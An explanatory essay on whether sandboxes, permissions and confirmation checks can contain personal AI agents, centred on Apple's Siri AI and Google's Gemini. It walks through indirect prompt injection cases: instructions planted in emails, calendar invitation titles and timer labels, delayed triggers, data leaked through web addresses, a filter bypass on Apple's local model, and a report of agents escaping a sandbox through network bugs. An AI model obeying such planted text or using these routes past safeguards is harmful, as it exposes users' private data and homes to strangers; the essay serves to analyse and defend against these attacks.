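# Can sandboxing and platform permissions contain AI agents that use personal apps and data?

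## What sandboxes and permissions control, and what an agent changes

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions for a user through tools or apps. A personal agent does this with the user's own mail, messages, calendar and files. At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, a presenter used the company's new assistant, Siri AI, to plan a party for a World Cup match. The assistant fetched the schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in old messages and drafted an invitation to a group chat, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. Meta's Muse and the open-source program OpenClaw also act for their users across apps and files.

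An AI agent that uses personal apps and data reads a lot of text written by strangers, and its language model will sometimes follow instructions in that text. Operating-system makers, especially Apple, argue that a platform can limit the harm if it controls its apps, their permissions and what users see. Critics respond that an agent can do damage with access it was legitimately given. Phones and computers already restrict what programs can do, and the dispute is over how well those restrictions can contain agents.

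### How an operating system separates apps

A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, devices, programs and network addresses a process (a running program) can reach. On Apple's systems, the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this limit. *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024) explains that when a program tries to open a file, the kernel first checks the policy attached to that process. Most policies block everything except a list of permitted operations, so a request for anything else fails with an error. A process cannot remove its own sandbox. Every third-party iPhone app runs in a sandbox, but on the Mac only apps from the Mac App Store must use one, and other developers can choose whether to do so.

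Each iPhone app has its own directory and can reach anything outside it only through services the system provides. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* says this is meant to prevent apps from "gathering or modifying information stored by other apps". Sandboxes also limit the damage from bugs. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the part of a browser that draws web pages, the attacker's code is restricted by that part's sandbox.

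When an app needs something from outside its sandbox, it gets access mainly through entitlements and permission prompts. An entitlement is a right to use a protected system function. The developer writes it into the app's signed code, where nobody can alter it afterwards, and the operating system checks it. A permission prompt lets the user decide. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* explains that an iPhone app needs the user's consent for calendars, contacts, photos, reminders, the camera and the microphone, among other things, and that the user can withdraw consent later in Settings.

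The Mac traditionally left files open to apps, but it now has further prompts for the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and for iCloud Drive. An app can access the whole disk only if the user adds it in the system settings, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Apps also need permission to use accessibility and automation features, which let one program operate another. Otherwise a program could get around the file rules by clicking the buttons in Mail.

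Before any of these controls apply, Apple checks both developers and their apps. It verifies developers' real-world identities before issuing the certificates they use to sign apps, and a developer whose identity is known has more to lose from shipping malware. Apple also reviews App Store submissions to check that they "generally operate as described", according to its *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*.

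Sandboxes, entitlements and permissions control whether an app can access a resource. They are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code makes the check and gives the same answer even if a model has been manipulated. They do not check why an app reads a contact or whether the user would have wanted the message it sends. This gap is tolerable, though not harmless, in conventional software because the developer decided in advance what the program does with the contacts, and a reviewer can test it.

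### What happens inside an agent

With an agent, much less is fixed in advance. Apple's *Secure your app*, a session for developers at the June 2026 conference, describes the basic loop. The app assembles a text from the developer's instructions, the user's request and some context, such as upcoming calendar events. The model reads this text and produces either an answer or a tool call, which names an action, such as sending a message, and supplies the details, such as the recipient and the wording. Ordinary code carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and produces another tool call or an answer, and the loop repeats until there is an answer for the user. The order of actions therefore depends partly on text that has only just arrived, which may be an email or a web page.

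The user's requests and the output of tools reach the model as one stream of text. Developers tag each part with its source, or role, and train the model to obey the user and treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine which role a model assigns to text. They trained simple classifiers to read the assigned role from the model's internal activations, then tagged text written in the style of a user's request as tool output. The style outweighed the tag in four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, where the classifiers still put the probability that this was user text at 76 to 88%.

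Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal confusion of the planted command with the user's was weakest, and 70% of the time when it was strongest. Ye and colleagues did not probe the largest commercial models. Training clearly helps against familiar attacks. In a separate test by the same team, plain planted commands succeeded in at most 2% of runs on every model but one, but a better-disguised version succeeded in 56 to 70%.

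Training of this kind is a probabilistic control because it depends on the model's judgement, which sometimes fails. These failures matter more when an attacker can try again with different wording, as is usually possible. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since in web application security 95% "is very much a failing grade". In its session, Apple calls a solution "an active research area" and advises developers to work out how exposed their apps are.

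### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

The attack is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), where they demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and other systems and foresaw attacks on assistants that read email, look up personal data and send mail. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where the user is trying to talk the model out of its rules.

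Apple distinguishes two effects of an injection. The injection may change the details of an action the user requested, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. Or it may change the action itself, so that an agent asked to summarize an email opens a web address chosen by the attacker, with the email's text attached. The misdirected message is harder for a permission system to handle because the user did ask the agent to send a message.

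Computer security researchers call this situation the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler kept a file of usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there and, because it did, let it overwrite the billing data.

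No access rule failed. The compiler, as Hardy put it, "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would not have had a capability for it.

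*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record reported that the NCSC also warned that the traditional fixes do not carry over to language models. In the compiler, separate lines of code produced the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model mixes the user's words with a stranger's before it chooses an action, which leaves the programmer no separate lines to label.

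What a hijacked agent can steal depends on what else it can do. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Together, these allow exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. An agent that lacks any one of them is much harder to steal data from. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* points out that a single inbox can supply all three, because it holds secrets, receives mail from strangers and sends mail. An agent can also leak data by loading an image from a web address, because the address can contain stolen text. Apple broadens the third element to any action with side effects, which seems right, since an attacker can also spend the user's money or delete the user's photos without any data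 leaving the device.

### A business dinner for six

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of a personal agent arranging a business dinner for six people. One guest, Mike, is badly allergic to Szechuan peppercorn, but this is recorded only in an old conversation or note. An agent that could see only what the user picked out for it would save the user very little work, so it gets to read nearly everything, including, in Green's example, the conversation in which the user learned that Mike was having an affair.

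| Step | What the agent must read | What a stranger could have written | What it must send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a date | Calendar, messages, email | Invitations, incoming mail and texts | Perhaps questions to the guests |
| Choose a restaurant | Messages, notes, contacts, web pages | Incoming messages, restaurant pages, reviews | Searches that reflect the guests' needs |
| Find a table | Search results, booking sites | Nearly all of it | Date, place and size of the party |
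| Book and tell the guests | Contact details, the restaurant's reply | The restaurant's reply | The booking, calendar invitations, messages |

Now suppose one of the incoming emails comes from a stranger who runs a restaurant's website. It contains instructions for any assistant planning a dinner to book there and to put a summary of the user's recent private conversations in the special requests box. If the model complies, the stranger learns about Mike's affair, even though the agent has permission to read the messages, contacting a restaurant is part of its task, and it runs the code that the developer signed and the platform reviewed. A log would show permitted requests from an authorised app.

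Some of the leakage needs no attacker. A perfectly obedient agent might paste thirty facts about the guests into a search engine because that gets a better answer. Green's errand is also an ordinary one. In Open to Debate's *Transcript* of a debate on whether to trust agents with personal information, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, gave nearly the same list for a birthday party: contacts, credit card, browser, calendar and messages.

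### The claim and the objection

The strongest case for platform controls does not depend on a trustworthy model. The maker of the operating system decides which programs run and what data each can open. If the agent acts through the system, the maker also decides which actions it can call, and can place a check between the model's choice of an action and its execution. Apple lets developers add such a check, and if their code refuses an action, the action never runs, even if a planted email has misled the model. The check may also ask the user to confirm a particular action, such as a payment. Apple recommends deterministic measures as the baseline because their guarantees are "easier to audit and reason about". The platform also controls how permission requests are worded and how hard permissions are to grant. In a statement of October 2026, which No Film School's *Here’s Why Apple is Issuing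 a Warning* reprints, Apple promised that only "very explicit user action" would give an app access to a whole Mac, and said that the risks of such access would grow as agents become more capable. With these controls, an injection might succeed against the model and still gain the attacker little. Scientific American reported Apple's position that its architecture limits risks that a competitor's might not, but also noted that as of June no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use.

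The main objection is that the harm passes through the openings that make the agent useful. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) compares a sandboxed agent to an impregnable prison with its front gate open to visitors and packages all day. The walls help by forcing traffic through the gate, but security then depends on inspecting that traffic. There is far too much for people to read, so another model has to inspect it, which makes the defence probabilistic again. Green worries about obedient agents "that never leave their sandboxes", each following orders from someone with no authority to give them. Fixed rules, such as a list of approved recipients, can also restrict the traffic, and for some tasks they may be enough. But the dinner requires a message to Mike, and a rule about recipients cannot distinguish the invitation from a message that repeats what another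 guest said about him in confidence.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one. One is whether the agent can get out of its sandbox. Sandboxes do have flaws. Green recounts that in 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems reached the open internet through previously unknown bugs in the one program that connected them to a network. Repairing such bugs or putting the agent in a stronger container makes escape harder, but doesn't address the other two questions.

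Even a perfect sandbox would not settle whether an agent can misuse the access it has been given. The hijacked dinner booking, for example, happens without the agent escaping its sandbox. That risk depends on which data and actions the agent has in the same session, and on what could stop it from carrying out a planted instruction.

Limits can also make an agent less useful. An assistant with no inbox or internet connection is safe from strangers, but it cannot book a table. People who refuse to use agents may also miss out on privacy benefits. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Whittaker's opponent in the Open to Debate event, argued that an ordinary person who can opt out of every data broker with a six-word prompt has gained "pretty powerful privacy protection". Thoughtworks restricted OpenClaw on the computers it manages, but conceded that it could hardly do so indefinitely if such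 agents are as productive as their advocates claim.

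## Siri AI: actions that pass through the operating system

Siri AI is the most favorable case for platform control, because Apple makes the device, the operating system, the rules for apps and the assistant. Apple (2026) announced it on June 8 and released it to the public on September 14, according to Apple's list of announcements. The release was a beta that users have to request. Owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or newer could join a waitlist in Settings, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data*. It did not launch on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, where Apple objects to giving rival assistants the same access.

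Apple promised a more personal Siri in 2024 but postponed it in March 2025, saying only that the work would take longer than it had thought. Willison, in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, had a hunch that security was the reason, since the assistant would read emails from strangers, see private data and call tools. Apple's engineers said in *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, that they had spent a lot of time on this combination while building Siri AI.

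### From a request to an action

Each request goes through a layer of the operating system that Apple calls the system orchestrator. According to MacStories, it combines the user's words with personal content, whatever is on the screen, facts from the web and the actions that apps offer. The personal content comes from the Spotlight index, a searchable record of messages, emails, photos and other material. Third-party apps can add their own content to the index. The actions come from the App Toolbox. Apple says the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device, while the language models run partly on the device and partly on servers. Scientific American, citing Bloomberg, reported that the largest of these models derives from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters.

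In one of Apple's examples, a friend texts about a potluck, and the user asks Siri what to bring and then to add a recipe to the Notes app. Apps offer actions like this to Siri through App Intents, which are pieces of app code that each do one thing, such as deleting a photo, and declare the inputs they need. Apple also publishes schemas, which are templates for common actions. In its session on securing agents, Apple explains that once a developer matches an intent to a schema, Siri's model can choose the intent as a tool. The model picks the intent and fills in the inputs, and the operating system then decides whether the code runs.

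This gives Apple an advantage over an agent that clicks buttons in other programs. The operating system may register a click without any information about what it will do. With an App Intent, the system can identify a call that will delete photos and stop it before it runs.

Siri can read more than it can act on. It answers questions about whatever the screen shows, and Willison (2026) inferred that vision models would extract the text, with no special code in each app. If so, a stranger's words can reach the model from any app the user has open, even if the app's developers did nothing to support Siri. In *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found the new Siri more powerful but "at the cost of deeper access". He notes that Siri and Spotlight now share one interface, so a user who pulls down on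 the screen to look for an app also invokes Siri. Users can restrict what Siri reaches, but each restriction also makes it less useful.

### Whether the model can reach the open web

Siri AI has two parts of the lethal trifecta, access to private data and exposure to untrusted content. The third is the ability to send data out. How much of that ability Siri has depends partly on whether its model can browse freely, because the model could put stolen text in a web address it opens.

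Apple's documents describe a narrower kind of web access. When a feature needs current information, it sends a query to Search, Apple's own service, which gets the information from the web and returns an answer, according to the privacy notice that Apple published for Apple Intelligence in September 2026. Mendes (2026), in *Apple tells Siri AI to clearly refuse requests to summarize URLs*, found a rule about links in the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, of the second test version of iOS 27. The rule, reprinted in ABP Live's *iOS 27 Beta 2 Update*, states that the model cannot access the content behind a web address and instructs it to tell the user so without offering a workaround. ABP Live took this to mean that Siri already could not open links and now had to tell users so.

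So the model does not appear to fetch pages of its own choosing, though the evidence for this is limited. A model usually follows its system prompt, but if a line in that prompt were the only barrier, it could sometimes fail. The limit probably lies in the tools that Apple gives the model, but Apple's privacy documents describe only the route through Search and do not rule out others.

An agent can also leak data through apps. Even an agent that cannot browse can leak data through a web address if an app offers an action that opens addresses. Messages, emails and public posts can also carry data off the device. An egress control is a rule that limits which outside addresses or recipients a system may send data to. Sending web lookups through Apple acts as an egress control for those lookups, but the other routes depend on the safeguards on actions.

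It also does not block text written by strangers. The owner of a restaurant's website can still write text for assistants to find, and Apple does not specify how much of a page's wording reaches the model through Search.

The lookups can expose private information even without an attacker. In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that users' requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*. That matches Apple's promises about its model servers, but not its current description of web lookups. Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, states that when Siri goes to the web, it may send all or part of the request to Apple, which may store it. Apple does not link these queries to the user's account, and users can switch off some of the storage, but a query's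 contents can still identify people. If the assistant planning Green's dinner included Mike's name in a search for a restaurant that suits his allergy, the query would still contain his name without the user's account details.

The ban on links also makes Siri less useful. A user who receives a link to a menu cannot ask Siri to read the menu and has to open the page in Safari. Safari's summaries cover only the page currently open.

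### What happens before Siri acts

Apple described two sets of safeguards to developers in June, one for actions that Siri calls and another for apps that build their own agents. The two sets differ in how much a manipulated model could undermine them and in who decides what they cover.

| Safeguard | When it applies | Kind of control | Who decides what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Before Siri runs an app's action | Deterministic once the system asks | Apple, with additions by the developer |
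| Unlocking | Before Siri runs a sensitive action on a locked device | Deterministic | Apple sets a minimum for each schema |
| Tool-call hook | Before an app's own agent uses a tool | Deterministic | The developer |
| Redaction | Before the model receives text | Deterministic if ordinary code finds the sensitive data | The developer |
| Marking of untrusted text | Before the model receives text | Probabilistic | The developer, or Apple for Siri |

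For Siri, the process starts with risk metadata that Apple attaches to each schema to describe the side effects the action can have. The schema for deleting photos, for example, is marked as having a destructive side effect, and every intent that adopts the schema inherits that marking. Apple also treats actions as potentially risky if they can send data out or change content the user shares with others. Developers do not have to declare that an action is dangerous, so they cannot forget to do it.

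Before running an intent the model has chosen, the operating system evaluates its risk using this metadata and what Apple calls the dynamic state of the system. Deleting a photo is always risky, while sending data out becomes more dangerous once the model has read something an attacker may have written. If the combined risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm, and the intent doesn't run if the user declines. Developers can also configure these checks for certain situations, according to an Apple engineer's answer in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* on Apple's developer forum.

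Requiring the user to unlock the phone protects against a different attacker, someone who is holding it. Siri answers from the lock screen, so without this check a thief could ask it to read out messages or delete photos. Each schema therefore has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the device first. Developers can make the rule stricter, but if they weaken it, their app will not build. For an intent that uses no schema, the developer sets the rule. The unlock requirement offers little protection from a planted email, because the user has normally unlocked the phone by the time the assistant reads the email.

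Confirmation is the safeguard most directly relevant to prompt injection. Apple's engineers class it as deterministic, and in one respect it clearly is, because an email can cause the model to call an action but only the user can press the button to confirm it. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the button will appear. Apple says that the system is "more likely" to request confirmation for high-risk actions, but it has published neither the threshold nor the signals that make up the dynamic state. Deterministic measures are supposed to be easy to audit, but an outside auditor would need to know when the system requires confirmation.

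Confirmation also works better against injections that trigger an unrelated action than against those that change the details of an action the user requested. If Siri asked to delete forty photos when the user had only asked for an email summary, most people would refuse because the request makes no sense in context. But when an injection changes the recipient of a message, the user already expects a confirmation request, and only the name in it is wrong. The safeguard then depends on how clearly the system displays the details and whether people read prompts, and experience with the Mac gives reason to doubt that they do.

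The dinner case is even harder, because the recipients are correct. Risk metadata describes the kind of action. As Apple explains the system, nothing in it distinguishes an ordinary invitation from one that also reveals Mike's secret, so the user would have to notice the extra sentence.

### The timer that carries a message

Apple uses the example of setting a kitchen timer to show that an action may need confirmation even if it spends no money, deletes nothing and sends nothing.

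The schema for creating a timer includes an optional free-text label, which the model writes. An attacker's email could therefore cause the model to set a timer whose label is another instruction. Setting the timer does no harm at that point, but when the user later asks Siri which timers are running, the app returns the label in its list, and the model reads the attacker's instruction in a new conversation that doesn't involve the email.

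This weakens the defence of checking each request separately for a combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The first request might have had no way to send anything, and the second might have one but appears to involve only the user's own timers. Any other action that saves text for later could also carry an instruction from one request to the next, including those that save notes, reminders, calendar entries or contact names.

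Apple responds that the system should not always skip the confirmation for a timer. The risk evaluation takes the current state into account, so setting a timer after the model has read untrusted material can trigger a confirmation prompt when setting an ordinary one would not. This is sensible, and it spares users a prompt for every routine timer. But the prompt is about whether to allow a timer, and a user could easily approve it without considering what effect the timer's label might have a week later.

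A more thorough remedy, which researchers call data-flow tracking, would mark the label as a stranger's text and keep the mark attached wherever the label went. Apple's account of the timer doesn't mention such a mark. Without one, there is no obvious reason for the user's own list of timers to be treated as suspect during the later request.

### Apps that build their own agents

For developers who want an agent inside their own app, Apple offers the Foundation Models framework, which lets them run a language model in a loop of tool calls and results. Apple's example is Loose Leaf, an imaginary social network for tea drinkers with an agent that organizes tea parties. The agent reads the user's calendar and a feed of friends' posts, orders tea and announces the party publicly.

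Apple tells developers to start by asking who could have written each input. Anyone can send a calendar invitation, and people listed as friends can post anything to a social feed, so both the calendar and the feed are untrusted. Developers should then consider the worst result each action could have. Ordering tea could cost the user money, and a public post could expose private data.

The strongest control in the framework is a check, written by the developer, that runs after the model chooses an action and before the action executes. Apple provides a hook that runs this code on every tool call, so the developer can put all the rules in one place. An error raised there cancels the tool call and returns control to the loop.

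The hook is deterministic, but it enforces only the rules the developer wrote. In Apple's sample code, it asks the user to confirm a tea order but lets every other tool run without confirmation, including the one that posts to the public feed, which Apple had just identified as a way for private data to leak. The sample shows how the hook works and is not a finished policy, but a developer who copied it unchanged would leave the user's private data exposed to that leak.

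A second hook runs each time the framework is about to send text to the model. Developers can use it to redact sensitive data, replacing it with a placeholder. The model cannot leak data it never receives, even if an attacker tells it to. But sensitive data can be hard to find. Ordinary code can recognise a card number or an email address by its pattern, but a conversation about an affair has no such pattern. A developer could use another model to find it, but the redaction would then be probabilistic. Redaction may also remove information the agent needs, such as a delivery address it has to fill in.

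The same hook can mark untrusted text with tags before and after it, a technique called spotlighting. Apple says this is probabilistic, because an attacker can write the planted text in a way that cancels the tags. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the style of a text outweighed the tag that gave its source, which suggests how this might happen. Apple still recommends spotlighting, since some models follow the tags better than others, and its engineers say Siri AI uses it alongside confirmations. This is reasonable because spotlighting adds almost no overhead, provided that no developer relies on it to stop a payment.

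### What Private Cloud Compute protects

Apple's best-known privacy promise for Siri AI covers data sent to its servers. Some requests need a larger model than a phone can run. That model has to process readable text, so Apple cannot use the end-to-end encryption that prevents a messaging service from reading its users' messages. Apple built Private Cloud Compute so that even the server's operator could not see the data.

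Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how the phone sends requests to Apple's servers. The phone first checks cryptographic evidence that a server is running software listed in a public log, and sends nothing if the check fails. It then encrypts the request so that only a small group of approved servers can read it. The equipment that distributes requests among the servers has no key to decrypt them, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The server deletes the user's data once it has returned the answer. Apple left out the remote login and general logging tools that administrators normally use, so its staff have no ordinary way to see what a server is processing. Researchers can download the server software and run it on a Mac to examine it.

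For Siri AI, Apple extended the system beyond its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, explains that the most demanding work, including agents' use of tools, runs on Google Cloud with NVIDIA chips. Apple kept the same requirements and added new checks. For example, evidence about the software on components that could leak user data if compromised must rely on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer and promised an updated security guide later in the year. Scientific American judged in June that people would largely have to take Apple's word for the new arrangement's security until outsiders could inspect it.

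These are unusually strong guarantees against a curious employee, a hacked data centre or a company that later decides to log requests. They apply only to data that takes this route and, as Apple's engineers told developers, do not cover requests an app sends to another company's model. In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) traced the older Siri's network traffic and found data about messages going to a Siri server outside Private Cloud Compute. That finding predates Siri AI and does not show what the new assistant sends, but it is a reason to check where data goes as well as how Private Cloud Compute protects it.

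Even on the protected route, the guarantees don't cover whether the agent is following the user's instructions or an attacker's. Suppose the phone sends the server a request that includes an email containing malicious instructions. The server runs the model exactly as Apple promised, but the email causes the model to produce a call to send a private conversation to a stranger. The server returns the call to the phone and deletes everything. At that point, the only protection is the check on the action. If the phone carries out the call, the stranger receives the conversation, even though no one at Apple or Google ever saw it.

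According to Apple's privacy notice, users can export a log of the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute. The log might help someone reconstruct an attack afterwards, but it would not prevent one.

### What outsiders have tested

The best-documented attack on Apple's models came before Siri AI. RSAC, which runs the RSAC security conference, attacked the small language model that Apple builds into its devices for apps to use. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that the attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials with random prompts. The researchers notified Apple on October 15, 2025.

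The researchers had to get past the model's training, which made it resist some instructions, and the filters Apple appeared to apply to the model's input and output. To overcome the training, they used a string of apparent gibberish that leads a model to carry out whatever task the attacker attaches to it. To get past the filters, they encoded the forbidden text so that the filters missed it while the user saw it normally. In the published example, the model insulted the user.

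In the study, a prepared attacker got past the combination of trained resistance and filters about three times in four. When one model is built into the operating system, a trick that works on it may also work in every app that uses it. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using such apps. This is a rough guess based on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one.

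RSAC wrote that an attacker might be able to reach health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app, but it did not report stealing anyone's data. Some of the coverage did not separate this possibility from what RSAC demonstrated. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*, for example, said the two methods "can allow" the manipulation of private data. To reach or manipulate private data, an attacker would also need an app that fed untrusted text to the model and let the model's output control something valuable. The trials did not involve Siri AI's orchestrator, risk evaluation or confirmations. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* points out that the attack exploited the local model being weaker than the cloud models, so the 76% does not apply to the larger models behind the new Siri.

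According to RSAC, the possible damage was limited to the data and functions available to the compromised app. A hijacked model in a fitness app could misuse fitness data, but the app's sandbox would still keep it from reaching the user's mail. Siri AI does not have that limit, because it is designed to combine content from many apps. A successful attack on it could reach much more, and the check before each action would have to prevent much of the harm that the separation between apps prevented before.

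Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, and RSAC had seen no sign that criminals had used the attack. AppleInsider reported that Apple had not publicly explained what it changed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the update blocks a whole class of attacks or only these two techniques, and attackers routinely adapt to defences.

Since Siri AI's release, reviewers have mostly tested what it can do. The technology writer David Pogue gave it 125 requests, and Christoffel (2026) reported the results in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, a headline that suggests most of them worked. Siri AI is evidently still capable under Apple's restrictions. But no independent security test of the released version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In such a test, researchers would plant instructions in emails, invitations and web pages, then count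 how often Siri selected the attacker's action, how often the system asked for confirmation, and how often users agreed. Until someone publishes those numbers, the case that Siri AI's safeguards work rests on Apple's description of their design.

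## Gemini and Android: harm from a calendar invitation

Outside researchers have tested attacks on Google's Gemini assistant, but not yet on Siri AI. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an attacker who knew only a person's email address could hijack that person's assistant by sending a calendar invitation. Using their own accounts, they attacked Gemini on the web, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, and they reported the results to Google on February 22, 2025. The assistant then ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the results are for an older version of Gemini than the one people use today.

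### How the invitation reached the assistant

The attacker wrote instructions in the title of an event and invited the victim to it. Google Calendar lets users choose whether to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. The stricter settings keep out strangers but do little against people the victim knows. The researchers give the example of a spouse, boss or colleague who wants to find out where the victim is.

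The attack started only when the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini then fetched the calendar, including the planted title. The victim did not have to open the invitation or click on anything. The subject line of an email worked the same way.

Google had designed Gemini with some protection against this. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and hands parts of it to separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Each agent keeps its working context private, and only the orchestrator can start an agent, so a hijacked Calendar agent could not start the Google Home agent.

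But the calendar agent had to report what it found, including the attacker's event title. The orchestrator, a confused deputy in Hardy's terms, treated the title as an instruction and started the other agents itself. The boundary between agents restricted which of them could call which, but it didn't stop the attacker's text from reaching the orchestrator, which had authority over them all.

Many of the planted instructions also told Gemini to wait until the user typed a common word such as "thanks". The harmful action then followed a message the user really had written, so a check of only the latest message would have found nothing suspicious. Apple's timer example raises the same difficulty.

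### What the researchers made Gemini do

The study describes 14 scenarios, and the table lists most of the ones the researchers demonstrated themselves. Three others are based on earlier results. Phishing would use the same method as a demonstration in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project, and a self-spreading worm would build on the theft of email data. For the third, another researcher had already shown that planted text could put false information in Gemini's long-term memory.

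| Outcome | What Gemini used | Did information leave the device? | Researchers' risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the windows | Google Home | No | Critical |
| Streamed video of the user | Zoom | Yes | Critical |
| Leaked an email's subject line | Gmail and the browser | Yes | Critical |
| Leaked the titles of six meetings | Calendar and the browser | Yes | Very high |
| Switched on the boiler or the lights | Google Home | No | High |
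| Found the user's approximate location | The browser | Yes, the internet address | High |
| Read abuse aloud to the user | Calendar | No | High |
| Deleted an event | Calendar | No | Medium |
| Started downloading a file | The browser | Only an ordinary web request | Medium |

Gemini could launch Zoom and the browser in this way only on Android, which allowed the assistant to open other apps. To steal the meeting titles, the attacker had Gemini add them to a web address and open it, so the attacker's server recorded the titles.

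The researchers adapted their ratings from a car cybersecurity standard. They scored the impact of each attack by its worst financial, operational, safety or privacy effect. They scored likelihood by averaging six factors, including the equipment and expertise an attacker needs and how much the victim has to do. They rated nearly every attack "very likely" because it took a laptop, an email address and less than a day of preparation. They report that 73% of the threats were rated high to critical, but the ratings they list come to ten out of 14, or 71%.

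These ratings are more useful for judging which harms matter than for forecasting attacks. None of the six likelihood factors measures how often an attack succeeds or how many people would attempt it. Some of the impact scores are also debatable. For example, the attack on the windows was rated "critical" for privacy because someone might photograph the user through them, while the risk of burglary was rated one level lower.

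The attacks on the home are the most useful evidence in the dispute over platform controls because they required no data to leave the device. An agent that cannot send private data to an outsider would be safe by the standard of Willison's lethal trifecta, but it could still open the windows. An egress control that looked for unknown addresses would not have stopped them, since the command went to the user's own house through a service the user had connected. Apple's broader category of actions with side effects covers these cases.

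The attacks also used only existing connections, such as the user's link between Google Home and the assistant, and no app had to break out of its sandbox. The Zoom attack shows how separate permissions can combine. A user who lets Zoom use the camera expects to decide when to join a call. Once Gemini could open a meeting link, whoever controlled Gemini could make that decision, without Gemini needing camera access.

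### What Google changed

Google asked for 90 days to deploy defences, and the study includes its response. Google required users to confirm more of the potentially risky operations, including those that involve several apps, control devices or use data from Workspace, its suite of mail, calendar and document services. It also improved the detection and removal of suspicious links and added a classifier model that looks for malicious instructions in content. It tested these changes by rerunning the researchers' attacks and many variations of them. Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working.

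The confirmations address the windows and the Zoom call most directly. If Gemini asks whether to open the windows just after the user has thanked it for reading out the calendar, most people will probably refuse. The classifier is probabilistic, so it can miss attacks. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) went further in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, which discusses the study, and argued that nobody can block such attacks as a class without new fundamental science.

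Nassi and colleagues were more hopeful, estimating that a combination of defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They assumed, but did not test, that an attacker would then need rare expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of work. One of their proposals is to run each request twice, with and without the outside content, and to ask the user whenever the actions differ. This would catch a calendar query that ends with the boiler coming on. It would be much less useful for the business dinner, where the restaurant's reply is supposed to change what the agent does next.

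The study also warns of an attack that closely matches the dinner scenario. An attacker could put hidden instructions in the name of a fake restaurant listing on Google Maps and wait for people to ask Gemini where to eat nearby. The attacker would not need to know anyone's email address.

### Declared functions

Google has since let Gemini do much more inside other companies' apps. In February, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) described two ways for an assistant to work in an app. The app's developer can declare functions for the assistant to call, or the assistant can operate the app's screen as a person would.

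The first route, AppFunctions, resembles Apple's App Intents. A developer writes a function, such as "create task", and specifies its inputs, such as a title, date and place. Android keeps an index of these functions, and the assistant selects one and fills in the inputs. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains that an app can always call its own functions, but calling another app's requires a permission that Android grants only to authorised system assistants. An ordinary app cannot get this permission by asking the user. To connect an app to Gemini, the developer must also register it with Google, and only named testers can use the connection until the app is published.

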